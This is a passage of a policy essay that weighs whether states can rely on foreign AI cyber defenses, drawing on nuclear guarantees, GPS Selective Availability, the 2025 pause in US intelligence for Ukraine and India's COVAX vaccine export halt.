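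These studies all examine whether guarantees kept states from building their own nuclear weapons, but a state receiving a guarantee mainly wants to know whether it would be safe. The best evidence on safety is more encouraging. Research by Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, summarized by LSE (2014), found that an alliance with a nuclear power helped prevent armed conflict, while stationing nuclear weapons on the protected state's territory added little. Protection controlled entirely from abroad can therefore work, at least against the kinds of attack that nuclear weapons deter.

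### France and Britain

France had American protection through NATO but built a bomb anyway. Its program sped up after the Suez crisis of 1956, when American pressure forced France and Britain to abandon their invasion of Egypt. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, though it stayed in the alliance. It could deter the Soviet Union with a much smaller arsenal than the Soviets had, because even a few French bombs on Soviet cities would have done more damage than conquering France was worth.

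Badalassi and Gloriant call France's recovered independence "partially illusory". The bombers that first carried French weapons, for example, relied on American-built tanker aircraft to refuel on long flights. Still, no American decision could have stopped France from keeping or using its bombs.

British scientists had helped the United States build the first atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut off most of the cooperation. Britain then built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Having its own capability earned Britain better access to American capability in 1958, when Congress allowed the United States to share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress themselves. In practice, only Britain met this condition.

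Two years later Britain canceled Blue Streak, a missile it was developing, and planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile that bombers could launch from a safe distance. In return it let American submarines use a base in Scotland. In late 1962 the United States canceled Skybolt, which was expensive and had failed its early tests. The cancellation made sense for the American budget, but without Skybolt Britain's bombers would have become less and less able to get past Soviet defenses.

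Within weeks, Kennedy offered Britain Polaris missiles, which were better than Skybolt because the submarines carrying them were hard to find. Britain supplied its own submarines and warheads, and the first patrol began in 1968. Britain had leverage because it already had warheads, the Americans wanted to keep their Scottish base, and Kennedy did not want to bring down a friendly prime minister. Most receiving states would have less leverage if a provider canceled an AI tool they had planned around.

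Britain still leases its missiles from the United States. The prime minister can order a launch without American permission, so an end to American support would not disarm Britain immediately, but the missiles would become harder to maintain over time. Britain is in much the same position as a state that runs a copy of a provider's AI model on its own hardware and relies on the provider for updates. Lanoszka points out that, of the two European nuclear powers, only France can do without American technical support.

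### West Germany and South Korea

West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. Two years later, American newspapers reported plans for large troop cuts in Europe, and West Germany soon joined France and Italy in a short-lived project to develop nuclear weapons. Yet Miller describes the American commitment to West Germany as perhaps the strongest the United States ever gave an ally. It included hundreds of thousands of troops and American nuclear weapons that West German soldiers had physical access to.

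In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy argues that a threatened ally wants both a guarantee and its own bomb, because a later president might withdraw even a guarantee that is good today. To keep the ally from building a bomb, the provider has to threaten to end its protection if the ally builds one and promise to continue it if the ally doesn't. Gerzhoy thinks the United States did this with West Germany, and that it worked because West Germany depended so heavily on American forces.

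The promise mattered as well as the threat. In the 1960s the United States proposed a NATO fleet, armed with nuclear missiles, that West Germany would help run. When President Lyndon Johnson dropped the plan, West German interest in a national bomb revived. Miller thinks this suggests that troops and consultation may not have been enough to reassure the West Germans, and that Gerzhoy doesn't make clear what would have reassured them.

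Lanoszka doubts that American threats were decisive and puts more weight on domestic politics. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969, about a month after Willy Brandt's new government took office. On either account, a very strong guarantee alone did not persuade West Germany that it could do without the bomb.

President Richard Nixon told South Korean President Park Chung-hee in August 1969 that the United States would not reduce its commitments in the Pacific. Within months Nixon was planning to withdraw a division from South Korea, which cut American forces there from 61,000 to 40,000 in 1971. In August 1970 Vice President Spiro Agnew said that all the troops would leave within five years. South Korea set up two new defense agencies at about this time, and in 1972 it began a secret weapons program called Project 890.

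Lanoszka has no document in which Park names the troop cuts as his reason for starting a weapons program, but the timing supports the explanation. Park had not started one in response to North Korean commandos' attempt to kill him in January 1968. The American nuclear promise and the number of American nuclear weapons in South Korea did not change when the division left, but Park had lost confidence in the United States.

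American officials discovered the program in late 1974 and tried to stop it by putting pressure on South Korea's civilian nuclear industry. South Korea had gone from importing less than 10% of its energy to importing more than half. It wanted nuclear power, which depended on American reactors, fuel and loans. The Ford administration threatened to withhold financing for a power plant and pressed France, Belgium and Canada not to supply sensitive equipment. According to a British record of a conversation with the American ambassador, the United States also threatened to end economic aid and remove its nuclear weapons from Korea.

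President Gerald Ford combined these threats with reassurance by postponing further troop cuts. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, and the program, still at an early stage, seemed to be over. Then President Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 planning to withdraw all remaining ground troops. South Korean ministers began hinting again that the country might build a bomb, and Lanoszka reports violations of nuclear safeguards into the early 1980s. Carter eventually gave up the plan.

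During this second scare, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States give South Korea the same nuclear umbrella it gave Japan. South Korea already had that protection, but the guarantee could hardly reassure the country if its own experts didn't know about it.

### What separated restraint from building

All four countries had doubts about the United States, so doubt does not explain which of them built a bomb. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) argues that only very powerful states, and weak ones without ironclad guarantees, decide they need the bomb. Miller objects that West Germany wanted a bomb even though it had about as good a guarantee as any state could get. Besides security, domestic politics and prestige also mattered.

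A country's ability to resist American pressure fits the outcomes better. Britain and France had their own scientists and materials, and they built their first bombs before the United States made restraint a firm condition of its support. In Miller's view, Washington gained a credible reputation for punishing weapons programs only in the 1970s. South Korea started later, needed foreign equipment, and relied on the United States for loans, trade and fuel as well as defense.

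Lanoszka concludes that a provider can more easily keep an ally from starting a program than make it stop. Threatening to abandon an ally altogether will not restore its lost confidence. The threat has to come with a believable promise to stay, as Ford's did. In the European survey, too, a conditional threat raised support for a bomb less than unconditional abandonment did.

An ally's lack of nuclear weapons therefore does not show that it considered protection an adequate replacement. Some allies did, but others wanted both and went without a weapon because the consequences of acquiring one would have been too severe. A provider of AI defenses might similarly use a state's dependence on its chips and software to deter it from developing its own AI capability. That would keep the agreement in force, but it would not make the receiving state any safer.

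### The South Korean debate in 2025 and 2026

South Korea has faced this unwanted choice for fifty years. In a Gallup Korea poll of 1,001 adults in late August 2026, 65% wanted the country to have nuclear weapons and 30% did not (김, 2026, *우리나라도 핵무장 해야" 국민 65%가 찬성*). Even among supporters of the governing Democratic Party, 60% were in favor. Yet 70% of respondents thought their forces were stronger than North Korea's, and only 39% thought the North might start a war, so fear of an imminent invasion can't fully explain the support for nuclear weapons.

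The American guarantee has become easier to doubt. North Korea has developed missiles that can reach the United States, so South Korea can now ask what de Gaulle asked about New York and Paris: would the United States risk one of its own cities to defend Seoul? Kelly (2025), in *Original Version of My Foreign Affairs Essay on South Korean Nuclearization*, adds that Russian nuclear threats made the United States hesitate to support Ukraine fully, and expects similar hesitation in a second Korean war. The comparison is imperfect because South Korea has a treaty with the United States and Ukraine had no American guarantee, but it shows that nuclear threats can influence American decisions.

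Conventional forces remain a sensitive subject too. The poll came a week after an annual joint exercise ended, which President Donald Trump had ordered the military to scale back sharply (詹, 2026, *韓國民調： 65%支持擁核、近半認同李在明收回「這個」*). One poll can't show whether the order changed anyone's mind. *Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Creedon, 2026) finds that allies are more anxious for reassurance than at any time since the Cold War, while American enthusiasm for giving it may be fading.

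The South Korean government still rules out a nuclear bomb because it would risk sanctions, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026), a Russian state media report. After an agreement with Trump in October 2025, the government chose nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons as an intermediate step. In a survey of 1,207 Americans described in The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026), 58% supported the submarines and 71% opposed a South Korean bomb.

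A country's willingness to go without nuclear weapons may also depend on its neighbors. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) describes an American survey suggesting that if either Japan or South Korea built a bomb, support for one could rise rapidly in the other. *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Rühle, 2026) argues that the American guarantee still dampens allies' nuclear ambitions, despite doubts about it. South Korea has fit that argument so far, since its government still relies on the United States even though most of its people say they want the bomb.

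### Where the comparison with AI defenses fails

A nuclear guarantee can deter an attack even if the chance of retaliation is only 5%, because the punishment would be terrible. Shared AI defenses protect a country by blocking attacks, so a tool that is available 5% of the time stops at most 5% of them. Failed attacks also cost the attacker little. In Britain's Zero Energy test, the cheaper successful attacks cost $168 each. If every attempt cost that much, a defense that stopped four in five would raise the average cost of a success only to $840. Defensive AI therefore has to be far more reliable than a nuclear guarantee to give the same protection.

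A shared AI defense also has to work every day. The United States has never had to fire a nuclear weapon to honor a guarantee, and if the guarantee lapsed for a few weeks, an enemy would still need time to prepare an invasion. But an intruder can enter a ministry's network on the first night that nobody is monitoring its activity logs.

Nuclear guarantees have always been weak against smaller attacks. After the commando raid of 1968, Park asked the United States to promise automatic retaliation for the next one, and the American envoy refused. Most attacks with AI will probably resemble that raid more than an invasion. They may be too small to justify a war, and the victim may not be sure who was responsible. The good record of guarantees in preventing armed conflict is therefore weak evidence that an ally can protect a country against hackers.

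A state that distrusts its AI provider gains less by building its own system than France gained by building a bomb. A nuclear weapon from 1970 would destroy a city just as thoroughly today, and France could deter a superpower with a much smaller arsenal. But a defensive AI model can become inadequate within months as AI advances, and an inferior one may miss flaws that a better-equipped attacker finds. Keeping the option to build later is also harder with AI, because the leading models will have improved by then.

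In another respect, nuclear guarantees were harder to believe than a promise to share AI defenses would be. A provider that sends an ally a software fix does not put New York at risk, so de Gaulle's argument mostly does not apply. The provider may still refuse because it is short of computing power or wants to keep a flaw secret, but these are much weaker reasons than the fear of losing a city. But American soldiers in Seoul make the American guarantee more believable because they would share the danger of an attack, while a provider could cut off a hosted model without abandoning any of its own people.

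Frontier AI also has far more civilian value than a bomb. West Germany gave up nuclear weapons and kept its nuclear power industry, so restraint cost it little economically. A state that gives up building its own frontier AI may have to buy foreign systems for its companies, hospitals and laboratories, as well as for defending its networks. Foreign AI companies would want to keep that business, but their government could also threaten to cut off more. In 1975 the United States could put South Korea's power plants at risk without withdrawing American troops. If a country relies on the same foreign AI model to run its businesses and defend its networks, it could lose both services in a trade dispute.

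## Satellite navigation, wartime intelligence and vaccines: shared services in a crisis

Satellite navigation, battlefield intelligence and vaccine supply are closer to defensive AI than nuclear guarantees are. The provider can make these services worse, pause them or divert them to others while the receiver depends on them. The United States has done this with GPS and with intelligence for Ukraine, and India did it with COVID-19 vaccines.

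### The deliberate error in GPS

GPS is a group of American military satellites that broadcast the exact time and details of their orbits. A receiver that picks up signals from at least four of them can calculate its position. Some of the signals are encrypted for military use, and anyone can use the others for free. Until May 2000, the US military added a random error, called Selective Availability, to the open signal so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons accurately.

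The US government's *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* compares GPS readings from a fixed station in Kentucky before and after the deliberate error was turned off. The radius containing 95% of the station's positions shrank from 45 meters on May 1, 2000, to 6.3 meters on May 3. The station had a better receiver than most people own. For ordinary users, the official *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* forecast that accuracy would improve from within 100 meters to within 20.

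The error also caused problems for American civilian agencies. The Department of Transportation wanted aircraft to navigate by GPS, so it set up a program to broadcast corrections that would cancel the error. Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst and former Air Force officer, points out that one federal agency was in effect undoing another's work. In 1996 the Clinton administration decided to end the error within ten years, and it did so about six years early. In 2007, according to *Selective Availability*, the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to add the error, which made the change much harder to reverse.

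The United States kept other ways of denying GPS to an enemy. Selective Availability added error to the civilian signal worldwide, so it hurt friendly users too. In the 1991 Gulf War, American troops were short of military receivers and carried civilian ones, so the United States turned the error off, which also gave Iraq the better signal. According to *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001), the military was by then working on ways to deny the signal in a single region. Regional denial would spare most American users, unlike the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models.

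### Why Europe, China and India built their own systems

The Clinton administration wanted to make GPS the world's standard by making it so accurate and reliable that everyone would use it. According to Weeden, it also wanted to leave other countries with no reason to build their own systems, so that they would all depend on one the US military controlled. The plan resembles the bargain over frontier AI, except that nobody had to promise anything. It worked on most countries, which never built their own systems, but failed with the larger powers.

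The European Commission proposed Galileo, a European satellite navigation system, in February 1999, while Selective Availability was still on. The reasons it gave in *Galileo* (1999) were mostly about future risks. Without its own system, Europe would have no control over systems on which people's safety depended, and European companies would struggle to compete in a market that the Commission thought could be worth €40 billion by 2005. The United States might also one day charge for GPS.

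The Commission had been willing to share a system if it got firm guarantees against disruption and a full role in controlling it. The United States refused to share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons. Weeden writes that the United States then tried several times to talk Europe out of Galileo, and that each attempt only strengthened European support for the project.

The worst dispute was about frequencies. Europe planned to put Galileo's encrypted government signal on top of a new American military one, reasoning that the United States could not jam Galileo's signal without jamming its own. In December 2001 the deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, asked several European defense ministers to intervene, but they did not make the decisions on Galileo. A 2004 agreement moved the European signal away from a direct overlap, and both sides promised compatible civilian signals and a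 free open service. Europe got this agreement only after it had committed to a rival system, much as Britain got American weapons information only after building its own bomb.

Even the possibility of rival systems seems to have restrained the United States. Some Pentagon officials wanted to charge for GPS, but the idea never got far, largely because fees might have encouraged other countries to build alternatives.

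Galileo cost far more than planned. In 1999 the Commission estimated €2.2 to 2.9 billion. France's Court of Auditors later expected a total of about $11 billion, though over a longer period, according to ITS International. Galileo began operating in 2016, eight years late. Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder* describes a 2021 audit that found the overall benefits of the EU's space programs were unknown because the Commission had not assessed them properly.

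China began work on its satellite navigation system, BeiDou, in 1994 and completed global coverage in 2020. By the late 2000s, China had spent billions of yuan on the second generation alone. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of Galileo, BeiDou and Russia's revival of its GLONASS system at tens of billions of dollars.

India launched the first satellite of its regional system, now called NavIC, in July 2013. The system was much cheaper, at $525 million, but only four of its 11 satellites work, according to ThePrint's *Born out of bitter Kargil lesson, NavIC was India’s answer to GPS*. A receiver needs at least four, so India has no spares.

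### Did the United States deny GPS to China and India?

There is little evidence for the popular stories that China built BeiDou and India built NavIC because the United States cut them off from GPS in a crisis.

The Chinese story comes from the 1996 confrontation over Taiwan, when China fired missiles into the sea near the island. In *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, Chan quotes an unnamed retired officer who recalled years later that the first missile hit its target but the army lost track of the second and third. The officer blamed the United States for denying GPS. Missiles can go astray for many other reasons, and nobody else in the article confirms the account. The article also attributes the crisis to a statement that Taiwan's president made only in 1999. China had already started BeiDou two years before it fired the missiles.

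According to a story told in India, the United States refused India GPS data during the Kargil war with Pakistan in 1999. Lele (2016), an expert at an Indian defense institute, knew of no official public information about any such refusal, only a few references in the media. Lele dates the start of work on India's own navigation system to around 2010, about a decade after the war. ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* still presents the story as fact, and in its version India wanted GPS to reveal where the Pakistani army was. GPS cannot do this, because it only lets a receiver find its own position. The story may really be about satellite photographs.

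Selective Availability counts against both stories, since the United States could not have used it on India or the Taiwan Strait alone. The United States might still have jammed the signal locally or refused to share the encrypted one, but refusing to share a better signal is different from cutting off a service a country already has. Neither story is enough to show that a provider will cut off its users in a crisis.

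Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial was enough to make allies and rivals build alternatives, whether or not the stories were true. Galileo supports their argument, because the Commission was worried about what the United States might do.

### Most users kept GPS as well

The new systems did not replace GPS. Many smartphones now combine signals from several systems to find their position faster and more accurately. If one system develops a fault, the phone can detect it and rely on the others. Europe built Galileo to protect itself against the loss of GPS. When Galileo broke down for about a week in July 2019, most people noticed nothing because their phones kept using GPS.

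Having several satellite navigation systems protects a user well against a provider that withdraws, but much less well against an enemy with a jammer. Designers put the systems' civilian signals on the same or similar frequencies so that they work together, which also lets one jammer drown out all of them. Weeden cites a 2024 report by an association of flight operators that found false satellite signals were affecting more than 1,500 flights a day. American export controls also restrict the sale of commercial receivers that resist such attacks. A state that uses two AI models to defend its networks could have a similar problem if both miss the same flaws.

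### Ukraine's week without American intelligence

The United States restricted its intelligence sharing with Ukraine on March 5, 2025. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, confirmed on March 12 that the pause was over, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms* (2025).

The cause was a political dispute. Donald Trump and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had quarreled in the Oval Office on February 28, and the United States had already suspended military aid. Just Security's *What Just Happened* says the intelligence pause was apparently part of an effort to make Zelensky negotiate peace with Russia. *The US will resume Ukraine military aid and intelligence* (Kakissis, Kelemen and Beardsley, 2025) reports that on March 11 Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a month-long ceasefire, and the United States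 said it would resume both aid and intelligence.

United24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government, reported that the pause affected targeting data and early warnings of drone and missile attacks, including attacks on civilians. Ukraine could not buy the missing satellite images from American companies because the United States blocked those sales too, according to Grey Dynamics' *US Temporary Withdrawal of Intelligence Support to Ukraine*.

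A Ukrainian officer quoted by the Daily Herald said that coordinates for HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had stopped arriving in "recent weeks", so the United States may have begun limiting the service before it announced the pause. Strikes using these coordinates had forced Russia to move its supply hubs far behind the front, and the officer expected Russia to move them closer again.

European partners could replace some of this. Valerii Kondratiuk, a former head of Ukrainian military intelligence, told United24 Media that the loss of satellite images was not critical because European companies had their own satellites, though these could fill only part of the gap. Missile warnings were probably harder to replace, since Europe had no equivalent in service to the American satellites that detect a launch by its heat.

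The military effect is disputed. Ukraine was losing its last foothold in Russia's Kursk region at the time, and soldiers there told The New York Times that the lack of American intelligence was "especially problematic", according to Meduza's *‘Especially problematic’* (2025). Russia retook about 110 square miles of Kursk between the Oval Office quarrel and the talks of March 11, according to the Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia’s Kursk*. But that period began five days before the intelligence pause was announced, and Ukraine had been losing ground in Kursk for months. A week is also a short time to plan an offensive. The pause probably sped up a likely defeat and increased Ukraine's losses, but the public evidence does not show that it caused the defeat.

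If this was the only interruption, the United States shared intelligence on more than 99% of the days between Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and the end of the pause. Ukraine could have learned little from that average about the week of the pause. The United States withdrew the service in the middle of a war because it disagreed with Ukraine about how to end it. The pressure may well have worked, since Ukraine accepted the ceasefire proposal six days later, though the suspension of military aid was also pressing Ukraine to accept. Ukraine had no American security guarantee, and the United States might have treated a formal ally more carefully.

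### India's vaccines and COVAX

COVAX was an international program that supplied COVID-19 vaccines, mainly to poorer countries. It depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, which produced the AstraZeneca vaccine. Serum accounted for about 85% of the supplies contracted for COVAX's poorer members, according to an International Monetary Fund paper quoted by The Wire.

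COVAX's backers had taken precautions. In 2020 Serum agreed to make 200 million doses for the program, and to secure them the Gates Foundation provided $300 million, which it stood to lose if the vaccine failed (Science Chronicle, 2021). Serum also signed an agreement for 1.1 billion doses, with at least 100 million due in the first half of 2021, according to Fortune (2021).

Infections in India then rose sharply. In February 2021 Serum's chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, said the company had instructions to put India first, but he did not reveal who had given them (Fortune, 2021). On March 25 COVAX warned its members of delays (Gavi, *COVAX updates participants on delivery delays for vaccines from Serum Institute*, 2021). Shipments had stopped by mid-April, according to NDTV's *India's Covid Surge Creates Vaccine Supply Turmoil Far Beyond Its Borders* (2021). The Indian government denied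 that it had banned exports, and The Wire reported that no formal order was public, but this made little difference to the countries waiting for vaccines.

By late March COVAX had received 28 million doses from Serum and did not know when it would receive another 40 million due that month, according to The Hindu's *India's COVID-19 vaccine export may be curbed*. Medical Xpress (2021) reported a total of 29.8 million on May 6, so Serum had supplied fewer than two million more doses in six weeks. Ten million of the 29.8 million had gone to India, which was also a member of COVAX. By the end of April COVAX was 90 million doses short. If Serum accounted for the whole shortfall, it had delivered about a quarter of the doses due.

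The shortage also left governments unsure how to use the doses that had arrived, as *Countries may stall COVID-19 vaccinations due to Indian export limits* (Jerving, 2021) describes. The vaccine required two injections some weeks apart. If a government used every dose for first injections, it might have none left for the second, but holding half back would leave more people without any protection.

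Serum resumed exports to COVAX only in late November 2021, about seven months after shipments stopped. Meanwhile, the program relied on other manufacturers and donations from richer countries. It had aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022.

India had a strong reason to keep the vaccines, as it was recording more than 300,000 new infections a day in late April. Taylor, in *Will India’s export controls doom supply for low- and middle-income countries?*, argues that the halt should not have surprised anyone, since wealthier countries had paused exports too. India had been a generous supplier and had no dispute with the countries that went without. Even so, contracts with the manufacturer and advance payments could not secure the doses once the government wanted them at home.

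A provider that used AI to design vaccines would face the same choice in a pandemic. It could share a design without giving up any doses, but only a state with a factory or a reliable foreign supplier could use it. A vaccine plant may therefore give a state more independence in biosecurity than its own AI model would.

### How the interruptions compare

| | GPS | Intelligence for Ukraine | Vaccines for COVAX |
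|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Fear that enemies would use the signal | Pressure on the receiver | The provider's own need |
| Warning | Years, because the policy was public | Little or none | One to two months |
| Length | About ten years | About a week | About seven months |
| Harm | Positions less accurate by tens of meters | Lost targeting data and warnings, with a disputed effect in Kursk | Up to 90 million doses late by the end of April 2021 |
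| Response | Corrections, then rival systems | Acceptance of the ceasefire proposal | Other manufacturers and donations |

The GPS error was the longest interruption but the easiest to cope with, because everyone knew roughly how large it was and engineers could design around it. The interruption to Ukraine's intelligence was the shortest, but it left no time to build an alternative, so only satellites already in orbit could help.

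COVAX had some warning but could do little with it, because hardly any manufacturer had doses to spare in the spring of 2021. A promise of advance notice is therefore much less useful to a state with no alternative supplier. A month's notice before losing a hosted AI model would help a ministry with a second model installed much more than one that had yet to order the hardware.

GPS also differs from vaccines in that adding users doesn't reduce the supply for others. A satellite broadcasts the same signal to any number of receivers, so the United States never had to take accuracy away from its own citizens to give it to foreigners, whereas each vaccine dose can go to only one person. Shared AI defenses include both kinds of help. Any number of countries can install a published software fix, but the provider's computing power limits how many can use a hosted model. In a worldwide wave of attacks,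 the provider's government would have to choose between domestic and foreign needs, as India did with vaccines in 2021, even if it had no hostility toward the receiving state.

### Whether a second system was worth its cost

The United States has not cut Europe off from GPS since Galileo began operating, so Galileo has never been needed for the purpose its supporters cared about most. Whether it was still worth building as insurance depends on how likely a cutoff was. Suppose Galileo cost €10 billion and losing satellite navigation would cost Europe €1 billion a day. A month-long cutoff would then cost €30 billion, and Galileo would be worth its price as insurance against one only if the chance of it happening during Galileo's lifetime were at least a third. The chance of an ally imposing such a cutoff seems lower than that.

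The case for Galileo therefore has to rest partly on its other benefits. It made positions more accurate, provided a backup against technical faults, and gave Europe something to bargain with in 2004. These benefits are real, but the auditors found that nobody has measured them well. China could more easily justify its own system as insurance, because it might one day fight the United States. India's NavIC cost a twentieth as much as Galileo, but with four working satellites it is a weak fallback.

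A national AI system would be a worse investment than Galileo in one important respect: it would be harder to keep useful. Galileo came eight years late but was still useful, because knowing a position to within a few meters was as valuable in 2016 as it would have been in 2008. New American satellites would not make Galileo's own measurements less accurate. The Commission expected to run and replace Galileo's satellites for €140 to 205 million a year, less than a tenth of the expected cost of building them.

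A defensive AI model, by contrast, soon falls behind. Woodward and Rogoyski think a determined state can always build last year's model, but keeping pace takes more investment every year. A state that wanted an AI equivalent of Galileo would have to pay for most of it again with each new generation of models, and an eight-year delay would make the project pointless.

The comparison with AI works better for cheaper forms of duplication. A phone maker that adds BeiDou to its receivers pays almost nothing toward the Chinese satellites. A state can similarly keep an open-weight model installed alongside the provider's hosted one, while the open-weight model's developer pays to train each new version. The state still has to buy the hardware and, unlike a phone owner, practice switching between the two.

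## Why security establishments still want their own capability

Keeping an open-weight model as a backup protects a state against a cutoff at modest cost, but many ministers, generals and intelligence chiefs want more. Some of their reasons are about security and others are about jobs, budgets and national standing, and politicians often mix the two.

### Work that defensive tools do not do

Security agencies use AI for much besides protecting networks and watching for epidemics. Intelligence officers need to translate and sort intercepted messages. Military planners compare supply routes and try to predict an enemy's responses. Offensive cyber units, such as Britain's National Cyber Force, set up in 2020, break into enemy systems. After the American cutoff of June 2026, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the best models used in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity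 now determine who wins wars (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

A state can't simply hand this work to its provider, because their interests sometimes conflict. Greece and Turkey are both American allies, and each plans for a possible war with the other. Neither would want to type those plans into a model hosted in the United States. No provider will help a state find out whether that provider is about to cut it off.

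Most of this work requires a model that the state controls, but not the best model in the world. An open model that is a few months old can translate intercepted messages well enough, and a state that has only promised not to build frontier AI is still allowed to run one. Offensive cyber operations are a harder case. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into Britain's test network Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra always did, so a state with an older model might be unable to enter a well-protected enemy network at all. That matters much more to Britain or Israel than to the many states with no serious offensive cyber force.

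Deterrence also depends only partly on AI. An attacker loses little when a cyberattack fails, so a state may need to threaten punishment as well as defend itself. To punish an attacker, it has to know who they are and be able to hurt them, whether through sanctions, expulsions or ordinary military force. AI would probably help most with identifying the attacker. A provider that sees attacks all over the world may do this better than the victim, although it might not want to name a friendly state.

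### Why a provider cannot easily share only the defensive half

A provider may struggle to give a state the means to repair software flaws without the means to exploit them, because defenders have to choose which flaws to repair first. Suppose a model searches a large program and lists 500 possible flaws, and the programmers can repair 20 a week. They need to know which ones an attacker could use, and the best proof is a working attack, which the defender could also use as a weapon.

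Restricting a state to its own systems doesn't solve this, because a ministry's copy of Windows is much the same as its rival's. Stuxnet, the malicious code discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, exploited several Windows flaws that Microsoft didn't know about. Anyone who searched their own copy of Windows thoroughly enough could have found the same flaws and either reported or used them.

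The provider has a few ways to keep the receiving state from using the model for attacks. It can deliver only finished repairs, but these won't cover software that only that state uses. It can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, but those refusals also stop defenders. Or it can keep the model on its own computers and monitor how the state uses it. If the model found 30 flaws in Windows and the state told Microsoft about 25, the provider could ask about the other five.

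Hosted access is probably the best method for the provider and the worst for the receiving state, because it is the easiest form of help to withdraw and reveals the most to the provider. A provider's reasonable fear of helping an attacker therefore makes shared defenses less dependable.

Close allies can get more capability than other countries. In June 2026 the Australian government received Mythos Preview, according to Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate, which welcomed the news, protects Australian networks and also hacks foreign ones. A provider may give an ally it trusts this much some offensive capability as well as defensive capability, while a neutral state or a rival would get the filtered version, if anything.

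### The expertise needed to use outside help

In their 1990 paper *Absorptive Capacity*, the business scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal asked why some companies make better use of outside discoveries than others. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it. This ability depends mostly on what the firm's people already know, so a company's own research both produces discoveries and keeps its staff able to use other people's.

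Economists had usually expected a firm to do less research when it could use its competitors' findings. Cohen and Levinthal studied research spending by American manufacturers and found signs that the opposite happened in some industries, because firms had to do their own research to be able to use what others had found. Firms also tended to spend more on research where outside knowledge was harder to learn.

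A ministry that receives a list of 200 flaws with suggested repairs still needs engineers who know its systems. Engineers who know the tax system, for example, can notice that one of the repairs would break its link to the pension system. Without them, the ministry is likely to either install every repair and break something, or put off the whole list because nobody dares to approve it.

Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to see why a new development matters, and so never start investing again. A state that stopped developing frontier AI for ten years might be left with engineers who had only worked with finished products and could no longer tell a good tool from a mediocre one.

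This is a strong argument for having experts, but a much weaker one for training a frontier model. The study covered manufacturers, and it inferred absorptive capacity from spending patterns rather than measuring it. It supports doing research related to the help a state receives, which could mean testing models, adapting open ones or training small ones. A research center at Britain's Alan Turing Institute made a similar recommendation in April 2026, calling for a standing group to assess AI for national security and for more people skilled in large-scale model engineering, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (2026).

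Experts also need current models to study. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, calls the AI Security Institute's early access to models "a system of patronage". If the institute lost that access for long, its knowledge would go out of date even if all its staff stayed.

### Bargaining with an alternative in hand

A state that has an alternative can refuse a bad offer. Suppose a hosted service is worth 100 units a year to a state and costs the provider 20 to supply. Without an alternative, the state would accept any price below 100, and if the two sides split the gain equally, it pays 60. If the state has its own system worth 50 a year, it won't pay more than 50 for the hosted one, and an equal split gives a price of 35. The state saves 25 units a year, even if it never uses its own system. If that system costs more than 25 a year to keep, the lower price alone does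 not justify it.

Governments bargain mostly over access and conditions rather than price, but having an alternative helps them in those negotiations too. It helped Britain after it built its own nuclear bomb, and Europe after it committed to the Galileo satellite navigation system.

The British government has a broader plan. Narayan told members of Parliament in July 2026 that Britain should secure enough foreign chips for now, spread its purchases among more suppliers, and build a few things itself, such as designs for inference chips, which run trained models (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* says the aim is to do a few things so well that other countries "can never" cut Britain out.

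Being indispensable differs from having an alternative because it gives a state leverage only if others believe the state might withhold what it supplies. *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026), published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's site The Strategist, doubts that Australia could use such leverage. Australia's minerals and data centers are valuable but would not force the United States to share its models, and threatening an ally is dangerous for a middle-sized country. The article concludes that "managed dependency is not enough" for the most critical systems.

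Britain's experience in 2026 mostly supports these doubts. When it asked for an exemption from the June export controls, White House officials saw "zero chance" of one, according to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026). Britain had more success in October with the AI Security Institute's access, but apparently through lobbying, and there is no public sign that it threatened to withhold anything.

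By December, dependence was affecting what British ministers were prepared to do at home. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to regulate frontier AI partly because Britain might lose access to the best models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute would lose its early access if Britain created a new regulator. Reynolds had other objections, including that no country could pass such a law alone, so his concern about access may have been convenient as well as sincere. Liam Byrne, an MP from the same party, replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Even so, a minister publicly gave a foreign supplier's possible reaction as a reason not to legislate, which shows that dependence can constrain a government even when no supplier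 has cut off access.

### Planning for a change of intentions

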